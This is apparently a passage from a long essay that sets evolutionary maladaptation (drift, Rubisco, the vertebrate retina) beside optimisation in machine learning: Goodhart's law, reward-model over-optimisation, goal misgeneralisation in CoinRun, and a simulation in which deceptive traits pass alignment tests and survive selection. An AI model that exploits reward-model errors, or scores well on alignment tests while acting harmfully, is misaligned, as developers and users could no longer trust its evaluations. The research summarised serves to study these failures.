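**Small populations.** Selection can't preserve an improvement whose benefit is too small to outweigh chance. The geneticist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. Suppose a site in the genome has a good and a bad version that differ in fitness by 0.01 percent, and mutations in both directions are equally common. The standard formula for the chance that a mutation takes over implies that, in the long run, an asexual population of 1,000 will have the good version at about 52 percent of such sites. A population of 100,000 will have it at more than 99.9 percent. If harmful mutations are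 ten times as common as helpful ones, the share of sites with the good version falls to about 10 percent in the small population but hardly changes in the large one.

Bighorn sheep show the effect of small numbers on a shorter timescale. After one population crashed, inbreeding reduced the winter survival of female lambs by 40 percent. Brady and colleagues report that the population recovered after conservationists brought in sheep from elsewhere. This case meets both halves of the test unusually well, because the newcomers supplied the better variants and their success was evidence that inbreeding was the cause. Inbreeding acts faster than the build-up of slightly harmful mutations that Lynch describes, but in both cases the population is too small for selection to keep harmful variants rare.

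**Conflicting levels of selection.** A gene that harms the animals carrying it can still spread if selection among sperm favours it. One example is the t haplotype, a stretch of chromosome found in some house mice. A male with one copy passes it to around 90 percent of his offspring instead of half, because it disables the sperm that lack it. Some versions kill every embryo that inherits two copies. In a model with only those two effects, the t haplotype spreads until two thirds of adults carry it and one embryo in five dies. It is much rarer in wild mice, so other forces must also hold it back.

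The sexes can also be in conflict. Brady and colleagues describe an experiment in which sexual selection made individual males more tolerant of a stressful environment while the population declined.

**Immigration.** Immigrants can bring genes suited to a different environment. In a Californian stick insect, populations that receive more immigrants have more individuals with the wrong camouflage for their plants.

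### The vertebrate retina

The retina is the most famous supposed design fault. In the human eye, light passes through several layers of nerve cells before it reaches the photoreceptors that detect it. The nerve fibres lie on the inner side of the retina, so they leave the eye through a hole in it, which creates a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its photoreceptors are in front of its nerve fibres.

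The nerve cells in front of the retina's photoreceptors may obstruct light less than they seem to. Long support cells called Müller cells span the thickness of the retina. *Patterning and Development of Photoreceptors in the Human Retina* describes them as light cables that guide yellow-green light past the nerve cells, directly to the cones, the photoreceptors for colour. Their shape, and the fact that they bend light differently from their surroundings, could let them work much like optical fibres. The evidence comes largely from dissected tissue. *In vivo cellular-resolution imaging of retina* says only that the cells may guide light, and notes that studies in living eyes are limited.

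Even a very good light guide through the nerve cells doesn't show that the layout is good, because the guide is useful only when those cells are in the way, and it does nothing about the blind spot. But the octopus eye is a poor stand-in for a vertebrate eye with the retina reversed, because it differs from ours in many other respects. Vertebrate photoreceptors also depend on a layer of cells behind them that helps renew their light-sensitive pigment, and a reversed retina would need that support from somewhere else. Nobody has built a vertebrate with a reversed retina and compared its fitness, so the case for maladaptation fails the first half of the test. The inherited layout is still a good explanation of why vertebrates have this kind of eye and octopuses have another.

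### Rubisco

Plants, algae and many bacteria use the enzyme Rubisco to attach carbon dioxide to a sugar, the first step in turning the gas into food. Rubisco is much slower than the vast majority of enzymes in central metabolism, with a median of about three reactions per second (De Pins 2025, *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life*). It also sometimes attaches oxygen instead, and plants then spend energy and lose carbon repairing the damage. These oxygen reactions can make up a quarter of Rubisco's reactions in land plants and cut productivity by up to half (Bouvier, Emms and colleagues 2021, *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off*). Plants compensate by making huge amounts of the enzyme.

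Rubisco evolved about 3 billion years ago, when the air held at least 100 times as much carbon dioxide as today and at most a thousandth of the oxygen. The enzyme sometimes reacts with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, but this did little harm then. Photosynthesis has since made oxygen far more abundant than carbon dioxide, so the organisms that rely on Rubisco helped create the conditions in which it performs badly.

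Rubisco's poor performance may be due to a trade-off. Two influential studies found that Rubiscos that are better at distinguishing carbon dioxide from oxygen tend to be slower, and proposed that the chemistry makes this unavoidable. *Photorespiratory Engineering from an Evolutionary Perspective* explains that the enzyme separates the gases mainly by how readily each reacts with the sugar, not by holding one in a binding site. This suggests a plausible mechanism for the trade-off, because a change that favours carbon dioxide can disturb other steps of the reaction. Plants such as maize, which concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme, fit the pattern. Their Rubisco averages 4.2 reactions per second, against 3.2 in ordinary plants, but is worse at telling the gases apart. If every Rubisco faces this trade-off, the enzyme may be close to the best possible for its conditions, and therefore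 not maladapted.

Bouvier and colleagues objected that the earlier studies had treated related species as independent, although many had inherited similar enzymes from a common ancestor. When they corrected for this, the link between speed and affinity for carbon dioxide (how well the enzyme works when the gas is scarce) accounted for 21 to 37 percent of the variation. The link between speed and the ability to distinguish carbon dioxide from oxygen accounted for only about 8 percent in flowering plants. Across all the traits, the family tree accounted for 30 to 61 percent of the variation, and all the trade-offs together accounted for 6 to 9 percent. Bouvier and colleagues concluded that slow evolution had limited Rubisco more than chemistry had.

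In *Rubisco catalytic adaptation is mostly driven by photosynthetic conditions*, Tcherkez and Farquhar (2021) replied that ancestry matters little compared with local levels of carbon dioxide and oxygen. They attributed most of the apparent family effect to computational artefacts, nearly identical sister species and traits that evolved more than once. Relatives also often live in similar conditions, so selection may keep their enzymes alike. A strong resemblance between relatives therefore doesn't by itself prove that anything prevented improvement.

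The trade-off also doesn't hold equally in every group. *Large variation in the Rubisco kinetics of diatoms* reports that the correlation between speed and affinity explained 36 percent of the variation among plants and other algae, but only about 1 percent once diatoms were included.

Bouvier, Emms and Kelly (2024), in *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants*, then asked whether the enzyme is improving. They found that its large subunit, which contains the active site, has evolved more slowly than 98 percent of other proteins. In flowering plants, it has gained about one amino acid change every 7.2 million years. Species whose enzyme had changed more tended to have faster and more accurate versions. From this they estimated that the average speed rose from 2.6 to 3.4 reactions per second over 160 million years. That is about 0.2 percent per million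 years, a rate at which doubling the speed would take about 350 million years. The trend is weak, since the amount of change explained only 4.6 percent of the differences in speed, and the starting speed of 2.6 is an extrapolation.

Laboratory work tests more directly whether better variants exist. *A map of the rubisco biochemical landscape* (Prywes, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested over 99 percent of the single amino acid changes to a bacterial Rubisco, using *E. coli* that needed the enzyme to grow. Fewer than 0.14 percent seemed fitter than the original, and only slightly. None of the 11 that the team examined in the test tube was faster, so the *E. coli* had probably just made more of the enzyme. A few other mutations improved affinity for carbon dioxide about threefold, but the two that the team could purify lost speed roughly in proportion. Almost no single change makes this Rubisco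 better overall, then, and there is good evidence of a trade-off between speed and affinity.

Plant Rubisco seems to have more room for improvement. In *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco*, McDonald, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a protein model to choose 49 sites in the tobacco enzyme, then screened about 400 variants in bacteria. Their best variant changed a single amino acid, from threonine to isoleucine. It was 29 percent faster and 43 percent more efficient in air, and it distinguished carbon dioxide from oxygen just as well. The change takes only one mutation from three of the four DNA codes for threonine. Evolution has had ample opportunity to produce it, yet it is extremely rare in plants.

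The variant may be rare because it has a hidden drawback. McDonald and colleagues showed that it assembles in leaf cells, but they suggest that plants might make less of it, activate it less fully or suffer from one of its by-products. They haven't yet grown plants that depend on it. Hanson Lab's *Breaking Through Rubisco's Bottleneck* reports a test in living plants with a different set of enzymes. The lab replaced tobacco's own Rubisco with reconstructions of ancestral versions, which were 16 to 20 percent more efficient in normal air. The plants looked normal and made about as much of the enzyme as usual. This is encouraging, but looking healthy in a laboratory doesn't show how fit the plants would be in a field.

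If those ancestors were better, the enzyme got worse in tobacco's lineage while it improved in flowering plants in general. Bouvier and colleagues argue that the two findings are compatible because their analysis covered only the enzyme's large subunit, and changes in the small subunit may explain the ancestors' advantage.

Better enzymes therefore exist, but nobody has yet shown that they make plants fitter. The evidence is consistent with plant Rubisco still improving since the air changed, but very slowly and within a partial trade-off.

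### Stuck, slow or misdirected

Populations that fall short for different reasons need different remedies. One useful check is to ask what more of the same selection would do.

| Shortfall | Effect of more of the same selection | What could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stuck at a local peak | None | A way across or around the valley, or a different starting point |
| Climbing too slowly | Slow improvement | More time, a larger population or more useful variation |
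| On a slope that no longer leads to the target | Movement away from the target | A change in what selection rewards |

Hatchery fish are an example of misdirected selection. Brady and colleagues describe hatcheries whose practices favour fish that spawn early, while climate change is probably making later spawning better in the wild. If the target is a population that does well in rivers, more generations of hatchery selection or a larger hatchery would make things worse. Similarly, stronger selection among sperm would make the t haplotype more common, which would kill more embryos.

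A population at the drift barrier still has beneficial mutations available and would keep more of them if it grew. It is easy to mistake for a population on a local peak because both have stopped improving. In the beetles, each male follows a cue that no longer leads to a female, but the population may only be slow to adapt, since selection still favours males that ignore bottles.

### Comparing failures with successes

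A list of maladapted traits has the same weakness as a list of convergent traits, because nobody knows how many cases it was drawn from. The examples are also the striking ones, such as the laryngeal nerve, which is famous because it looks bad, and the eye, which is famous because it works so well. Brady and colleagues found that hundreds of evolutionary studies a year mention adaptation and fewer than 40 mention maladaptation, but these counts are better evidence of what biologists look for than of what is common.

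Surveys of transplant experiments are more informative than famous cases. In these experiments, biologists move organisms between sites and check whether the locals do better than the newcomers. The locals do better in about 70 percent of comparisons. Brady and colleagues think the true share may be lower, because researchers tend to choose places where they expect local adaptation and may not publish results that fail to show it. But in some of the other 30 percent, the locals may have an advantage that was too small to detect. Doing better than newcomers also doesn't prove that the locals have the best variant available to them.

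Another survey estimated that the average trait value was at least one standard deviation from the best value in 64 percent of cases. How much this reduces fitness depends on the width of the peak. Being one standard deviation off reduces mean fitness by about 10 percent in the earlier example, where ω is 8, but by only 1 percent when ω is 100.

A fair comparison would start with a random sample of traits, drawn before anyone knew how well they worked. For enzymes, researchers could pick at random from a genome instead of starting with Rubisco. They would name the alternative to each trait in advance, measure fitness where the organism lives and report the size of any shortfall. They would count independent lineages rather than species, as in studies of convergence, and allow for extinction, which removes many of the worst failures before anyone can sample them.

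## Proxies: when search succeeds at the wrong target

AI developers who train on proxies may get exactly what they selected for and still miss what they wanted, like hatcheries that favour early spawners. A stronger search can even improve results on the proxy while making them worse on the real goal.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People more often quote a later version by Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure fails. *New paper* (2018), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates them with height as a proxy for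 basketball skill.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score | A random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6'3" |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme scores | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Someone raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal, or the reverse | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
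| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals exploits the measure | Aspiring players lie about their height |

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The first objection is somewhat persuasive, because regressional error makes a measure less useful, but under simple assumptions more selection still helps, while the other mechanisms can make more selection harmful.

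### Choosing the best of 1,000

Suppose each of 1,000 candidates has a true value V, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. You can see only a proxy score, U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V and has the same distribution.

If you could choose by true value, the best candidate would have an expected value of 3.24. The proxy score has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score, and the candidate with the highest score has an expected value of 2.29. You would do equally well by choosing the best of about 56 candidates by true value.

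Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With averages of zero and normal distributions, it is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Expected value rises steadily with the score, so picking the top scorer from a million candidates instead of 1,000 raises its expected value from 2.29 to 3.44. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart problem, because you can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a score. Discounting gives you a better estimate of each candidate's value, but here it doesn't change which candidate comes first.

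The result depends heavily on the error's distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. One example is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with very fat tails. The table gives the chosen candidate's expected value when V is normal and the error is either normal or Cauchy with a scale of 1.

| Candidates | Chosen by value | Chosen by proxy, normal error | Chosen by proxy, Cauchy error |
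| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.006 |

With Cauchy error, choosing from more than about six candidates makes the outcome worse. When the error is normal, a score of 10 usually comes from a value near 5 and an error near 5, because two fairly unusual numbers are much more likely than one extreme one. With Cauchy error, an error of 10 is not very unusual, but a value of 5 is still rare, so the highest score almost always belongs to the candidate with the largest error, whose value is no better than average.

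Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors in a proxy, the expected value of candidates scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. This holds when the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, expected value grows without limit, provided that value has no upper bound.

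They also show that a common safeguard can fail. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they often penalise it for moving too far from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q gives the original model's probability of each answer and P the new model's. The divergence is zero if the two are identical.

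Suppose that one in 100 million of the original model's answers mistakenly gets a reward of at least 10,000. Training could raise the frequency of those answers to one in 1,000. The average reward would rise by at least about 10, but the divergence would be only about 0.01, because the other 999 answers in 1,000 would be as before. Always picking the better of two answers gives a divergence of about 0.19. So the penalty would barely increase, and the model's real usefulness would hardly change.

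Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found mostly light ones. A targeted search for high-scoring strings also found none that would let a model gain much reward with little divergence. These results are reassuring about those reward models, but the guarantee for light tails assumes that errors are independent of value, which is probably not true of real reward models.

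In the Cauchy example, selection becomes useless but never harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case the weak form of Goodhart's law and the harmful case the strong form. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which one occurs. Selection can be harmful, for example, when achieving a high score reduces value.

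### Goals that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this kind of trade-off. People care about several attributes of the world, but the AI system's goal includes only some of them.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Space and attention are limited, which the example models by capping the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so they tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality.

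Suppose that revenue and engagement both start at 3, and diversity and well-being at 6.4, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources to the first two, the total rises until all four are at 5, where it reaches 20. But the proxy keeps rising after that. It peaks when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero, where the total is only 14.1.

The loss stops there because no attribute in this version can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large under these conditions:

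- Resources are limited, and lowering any attribute always frees some of them to raise another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given standard. Diminishing returns to each attribute, for example, can ensure this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.
- The goal never changes, and the system pursues it to the limit.

The theorem assumes that reducing an omitted attribute frees resources, so it applies to attributes that compete with the stated goal. If a website's revenue depended on its users' well-being, cutting well-being would free nothing, and maximising revenue would partly protect their well-being. The theorem also describes what happens when optimisation is pushed to its limit, whereas earlier in the process, everyone in the example was better off.

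Changing the last condition lets people halt the system or revise its goal as circumstances change, each time naming the attributes that matter most at the margin. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves outcomes if the system moves slowly enough between revisions and doesn't waste resources. If it might waste them, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Holding the omitted attributes constant also works, but that is difficult for a designer who can't list them.

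Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a fixed goal must contain to be safe when a very capable system pursues it. Their lower bound, in bits, is

(1/a) × KL(t‖b).

Here a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any one chosen outcome. t is the expected value below which a result counts as catastrophic, and b is roughly the value that would result from maximising an unrelated goal. The KL term measures how different two coins are when one lands heads with probability t and the other with probability b. If t is 0.5 and b is 0.001, it is about 4 bits. With those values, if a is one in a billion, the goal must contain at least 4 billion bits (500 megabytes) of information about what people want.

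The bound is large because the theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others, so learning that one outcome is bad doesn't help predict the value of a nearly identical one. The structureless landscapes of the no free lunch theorem are much the same, but human preferences have far more structure. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to clusters of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the bound may stay just as large. But their argument assumes that all the outcomes in a cluster are attainable in the same circumstances. If different outcomes in a cluster are attainable in different circumstances, a system can reach some outcome in a large cluster much more reliably than it can reach a single outcome.

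They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, weakly optimising even a goal that contains very little information can improve on the starting point. A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), separates disappointing results from disastrous ones by comparing performance with two reference points: what would happen without the AI system, and a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is typically far worse. By this standard, the website's fall from 18.8 to 14.1 is a loss but not obviously a catastrophe.

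### Over-optimising a reward model

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how quickly a learned proxy can become unreliable under optimisation. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised answers against each proxy and scored them with the gold model.

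The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, where a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak came at 1,000 answers, the formula would put the return to zero at about 50 billion answers, so this method of selection spoils slowly. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, followed a similar curve.

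Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. A proxy may learn, for example, that longer answers tend to be better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

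Some newer methods train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits their results. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem.

The 2022 experiments left open how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. The gain in true reward can be at most

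σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, data are plentiful and further optimisation can still help. Once K exceeds the other term, the bound stops rising, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

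Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit slowly. When M is large, squaring the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to a million, raises the limit by only about 41 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0 percent of the variation compared with 99.2 percent for the square-root form. They selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train new models, so the result may not hold exactly in full training runs. They also cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which pessimistic scoring or combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation.

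In both the 2022 and 2026 experiments, the gold model's output was correct by definition, so more comparisons brought the proxy closer to the truth. With human raters, more comparisons bring the proxy closer to what the raters choose, including any preference they have for confident wrong answers.

### CoinRun

A proxy can also arise when the reward is exactly right. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they tested it on levels with the coin in random places, it still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

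This is goal misgeneralisation: a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them in pursuit of the wrong goal. On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned exactly the same reward, so the reward gave gradient descent no reason to favour one over the other. Langosco and colleagues think that going right was simply easier to learn. (The jewel beetles that court beer bottles make a similar mistake.)

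The problem can be hard to see from success rates alone. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar network collected the coin in 59.13 percent of the changed levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent, largely because the coin is often on the way. The small difference may just reflect the trained network's skill at staying alive.

That network had trained on 100,000 different levels, but another million of the same kind would not have helped, because the coin would have been at the end of those too. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the error by placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for a network to find them anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner. The network kept heading for the corner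 until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

More data therefore keeps a system from learning the proxy instead of the target if the data includes cases where the two differ and the reward is correct in those cases. Both conditions are easy to meet in CoinRun, because the designers knew which feature to vary and the game always detects the coin correctly. The second condition fails when a rater can't spot false statements, because the rater will reward them in new situations as readily as in familiar ones.

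Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow line. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Neither choice was wrong in itself, because training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, the network earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, but in tests where they were plentiful, the network often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests. It seems to have learned to value a means to the goal.

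### Selecting models by alignment tests

Developers also select between models by keeping those that do well in tests and building on them. Eicher (2026) simulated this as evolution in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how well it scores in alignment tests and another for its true value to the world. Models with higher test scores leave more copies. A belief that scores well but does harm counts as deceptive.

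Even a good test leaves many deceptive beliefs in the pool. If score and true value are normally distributed around zero with a correlation of 0.8, 10 percent of beliefs are deceptive. With no correlation, 25 percent are, and selection raised that share to about 35 percent on average in Eicher's simulations. Selection removed beliefs that scored badly, but it couldn't distinguish a harmful belief from a good one with the same score.

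Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters: a good one, a roughly neutral one with lower scores, and a harmful one that scored as well as the good one. When the harmful cluster made up 10 percent of the pool, deceptive beliefs made up 32 percent of the final population.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of selection. The 10 percent covers only beliefs from the harmful cluster, but the 32 percent includes beliefs from any cluster with a positive score and a negative value. The neutral cluster's average value is only slightly positive, so it must have contained many such beliefs from the start. If the other two clusters were the same size, removing every neutral belief would raise the harmful cluster's share only from 10 to 18 percent. The rise from 25 to 35 percent is better evidence because both figures count deceptive beliefs the same way.

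Eicher also tried several remedies. Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs didn't help by itself, and average true value fell. Evaluators that gradually improved at detecting harm cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' test scores also fell. Combining better evaluators, changing tests and mutation worked best. Mutation swaps some beliefs for new ones between generations. The combination cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no significant change in test scores.

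Eicher concludes that no single remedy is enough. The simulations support this within the model, but they don't show that all three remedies are necessary, because Eicher didn't test them in pairs. Better evaluators and mutation might have worked as well without changes to the tests. Eicher also improved the simulated evaluators by directly raising the correlation between score and true value, which real developers would have to find a way to do. The model's beliefs act independently and their values mostly stay fixed, which drastically simplifies a neural network. The model makes it plausible that repeated selection on an imperfect test preserves harmful traits that pass it, but its percentages are not estimates for real AI systems.

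## Why gradient descent finds solutions that are rare by count

In CoinRun, two goals earned the same reward, and the network learned the one its designers didn't want. Every training run has multiple solutions that score equally well, usually far more than two.

Seven on/off switches have 128 possible settings, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions that output yes or no for each setting. If the training data give the right answer for 64 of the settings, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the data perfectly. These functions include every possible pattern of answers on the other 64 settings, so only about 1 in 220 billion of them gets at least 90 percent of those settings right.

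By this count, a network that fits its training data should almost always fail on new data. In practice, trained networks usually do well on new data that resemble the old, even though they can also learn solutions that fit only the training data. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on photographs with random labels. The networks learned those labels, although nothing they learned could carry over to new photographs.

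We therefore need to explain how gradient descent reaches a low training error without stopping at a poor local optimum, and why the solution it finds also works on new data.

### Saddle points

A point where the gradient is zero is a local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. Suppose each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. A quarter of these points would be minima with two parameters, but only about 1 in 10³⁰ with 100 parameters. Nearly all the others in the 100-parameter case would be saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so it can still be reduced.

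In real networks, the curvatures in different directions at a flat point are not independent. Dauphin and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, drew on results that physicists derived for random functions with many variables. In such functions, the higher the error at a flat point, the larger the share of directions that lead down from it. Flat points with a high error are therefore almost always saddles, and local minima have errors close to the lowest possible error. Dauphin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network trained on shrunken images.

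Saddles can still cause long delays, because gradient descent takes smaller steps when the curvature is smaller. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a downward curvature of 1, a network takes about 70 steps to go from 0.001 to 1 unit away from the saddle. With a curvature of 0.01, it takes about 6,900. The loss hardly changes for most of that time, so the run looks stuck even though the network is still moving away from the saddle.

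Some of the saddles reported in earlier studies may not have been flat points. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, found that the methods researchers use to locate flat points often stop where the slope isn't zero.

Bad local minima also exist. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, constructed datasets that produce them. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, proved that a common kind of network with one hidden layer has infinitely many local minima on almost all practical datasets. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) constructs bad minima for networks of any depth and width. These results don't show how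 often training ends in a bad minimum.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured this for small networks trained to imitate another network with known weights. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes and verified by computer that the stuck runs had reached true local minima.

| Neurons in the network to imitate | Stuck runs, same number of neurons | Stuck runs, one extra neuron | Stuck runs, two extra neurons |
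| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

Each extra neuron enlarges the space that gradient descent has to search, but makes the search more likely to succeed because it adds directions in which the network can get round an obstacle, much as extra mutations can take a population round a fitness valley. Modern networks usually have far more parameters than they need to fit their data, which is probably one reason they rarely get stuck at a high training error. However, Safran and Shamir's networks had at most 20 neurons, and bad minima might reappear in larger networks that have only two more neurons than they need.

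### Low-loss paths between solutions

In 2018 two teams independently found that solutions that look like separate minima often belong to one connected region of low loss. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts and first tested points on the straight line between each pair's parameters. Halfway along that line, one type of network misclassified 90 percent of test images, no better than guessing among the ten classes.

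They then looked for a path with one bend. They placed a third network between the two, picked a random point on the path, moved the third network to lower the loss at that point, and repeated this many times. The error stayed almost constant along the finished path.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, connected pairs of trained networks with a chain of intermediate networks, then moved each intermediate network downhill at right angles to the chain. The loss along the resulting paths was nearly flat, although the share of misclassified test images rose slightly. The networks at the two ends had learned different things, since the sets of images they misclassified overlapped by at most 70 percent.

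Pigliucci feared that a drawing of hills would hide routes like this one. The straight line between two networks fails partly for the trivial reason that averaging them usually mixes neurons that do unrelated jobs. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways without changing the function the network computes, so neurons in the same position in two networks rarely match.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the finding to networks that generate data and to others that learn by comparing examples. But as *Model Merging* (2026) notes, the theory behind it covers only particular cases, not deep networks in general. The choice of training algorithm also matters. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), Zhang, Kim and colleagues compared AdamW and Muon, two refinements of gradient descent. They proved that in one small network the two algorithms reach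 perfect solutions with a barrier between them. When they pretrained GPT-2, a small language model, they found a low-loss path between the two algorithms' solutions, but the statistical structure of the weights changed along it.

Researchers also knew both endpoints when they built these paths, whereas gradient descent runs without a known endpoint. A connected region of low training loss can contain both networks that succeed on new data and networks that fail, so connectivity helps explain why training reaches a low loss but not which solution it finds.

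### Simple functions take up more room

Counting functions treats them all as equally likely, but training searches through parameters, and many parameter settings can compute the same function. A function that takes up more of the parameter space is easier to find, just as the symmetrical tile shapes were common because many genomes produced them.

A single neuron with two on–off inputs already shows the effect. It outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. There are 16 yes-or-no functions of two inputs, so if all were equally likely, each would come up about 6 percent of the time. But if w₁, w₂ and b are random draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, the neuron computes "always yes" 28 percent of the time and "always no" another 28 percent. It computes "yes only if both inputs are on" 1.5 percent of the time, and it can't compute "yes if exactly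 one is on".

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied larger networks on the seven-switch problem in *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*. Each extra bit of description length roughly doubles the number of functions, so complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones. But networks with random weights computed simple functions so much more often that this bias could offset the difference in numbers. When they changed the random starting weights to weaken this bias, networks still fitted the training data but did worse on new inputs if the true function was simple.

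This explains training only if gradient descent finds functions in proportion to their volume. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) tested that in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*. They trained networks many times and recorded how often each function appeared, identifying functions by their predictions on a test set. They also estimated how often random parameters that fit the training data would give the same function. The two probabilities were strongly correlated over many orders of magnitude, and the details of the training algorithm made a smaller difference. The estimates for random parameters relied on approximations, because direct sampling would have taken far too long.

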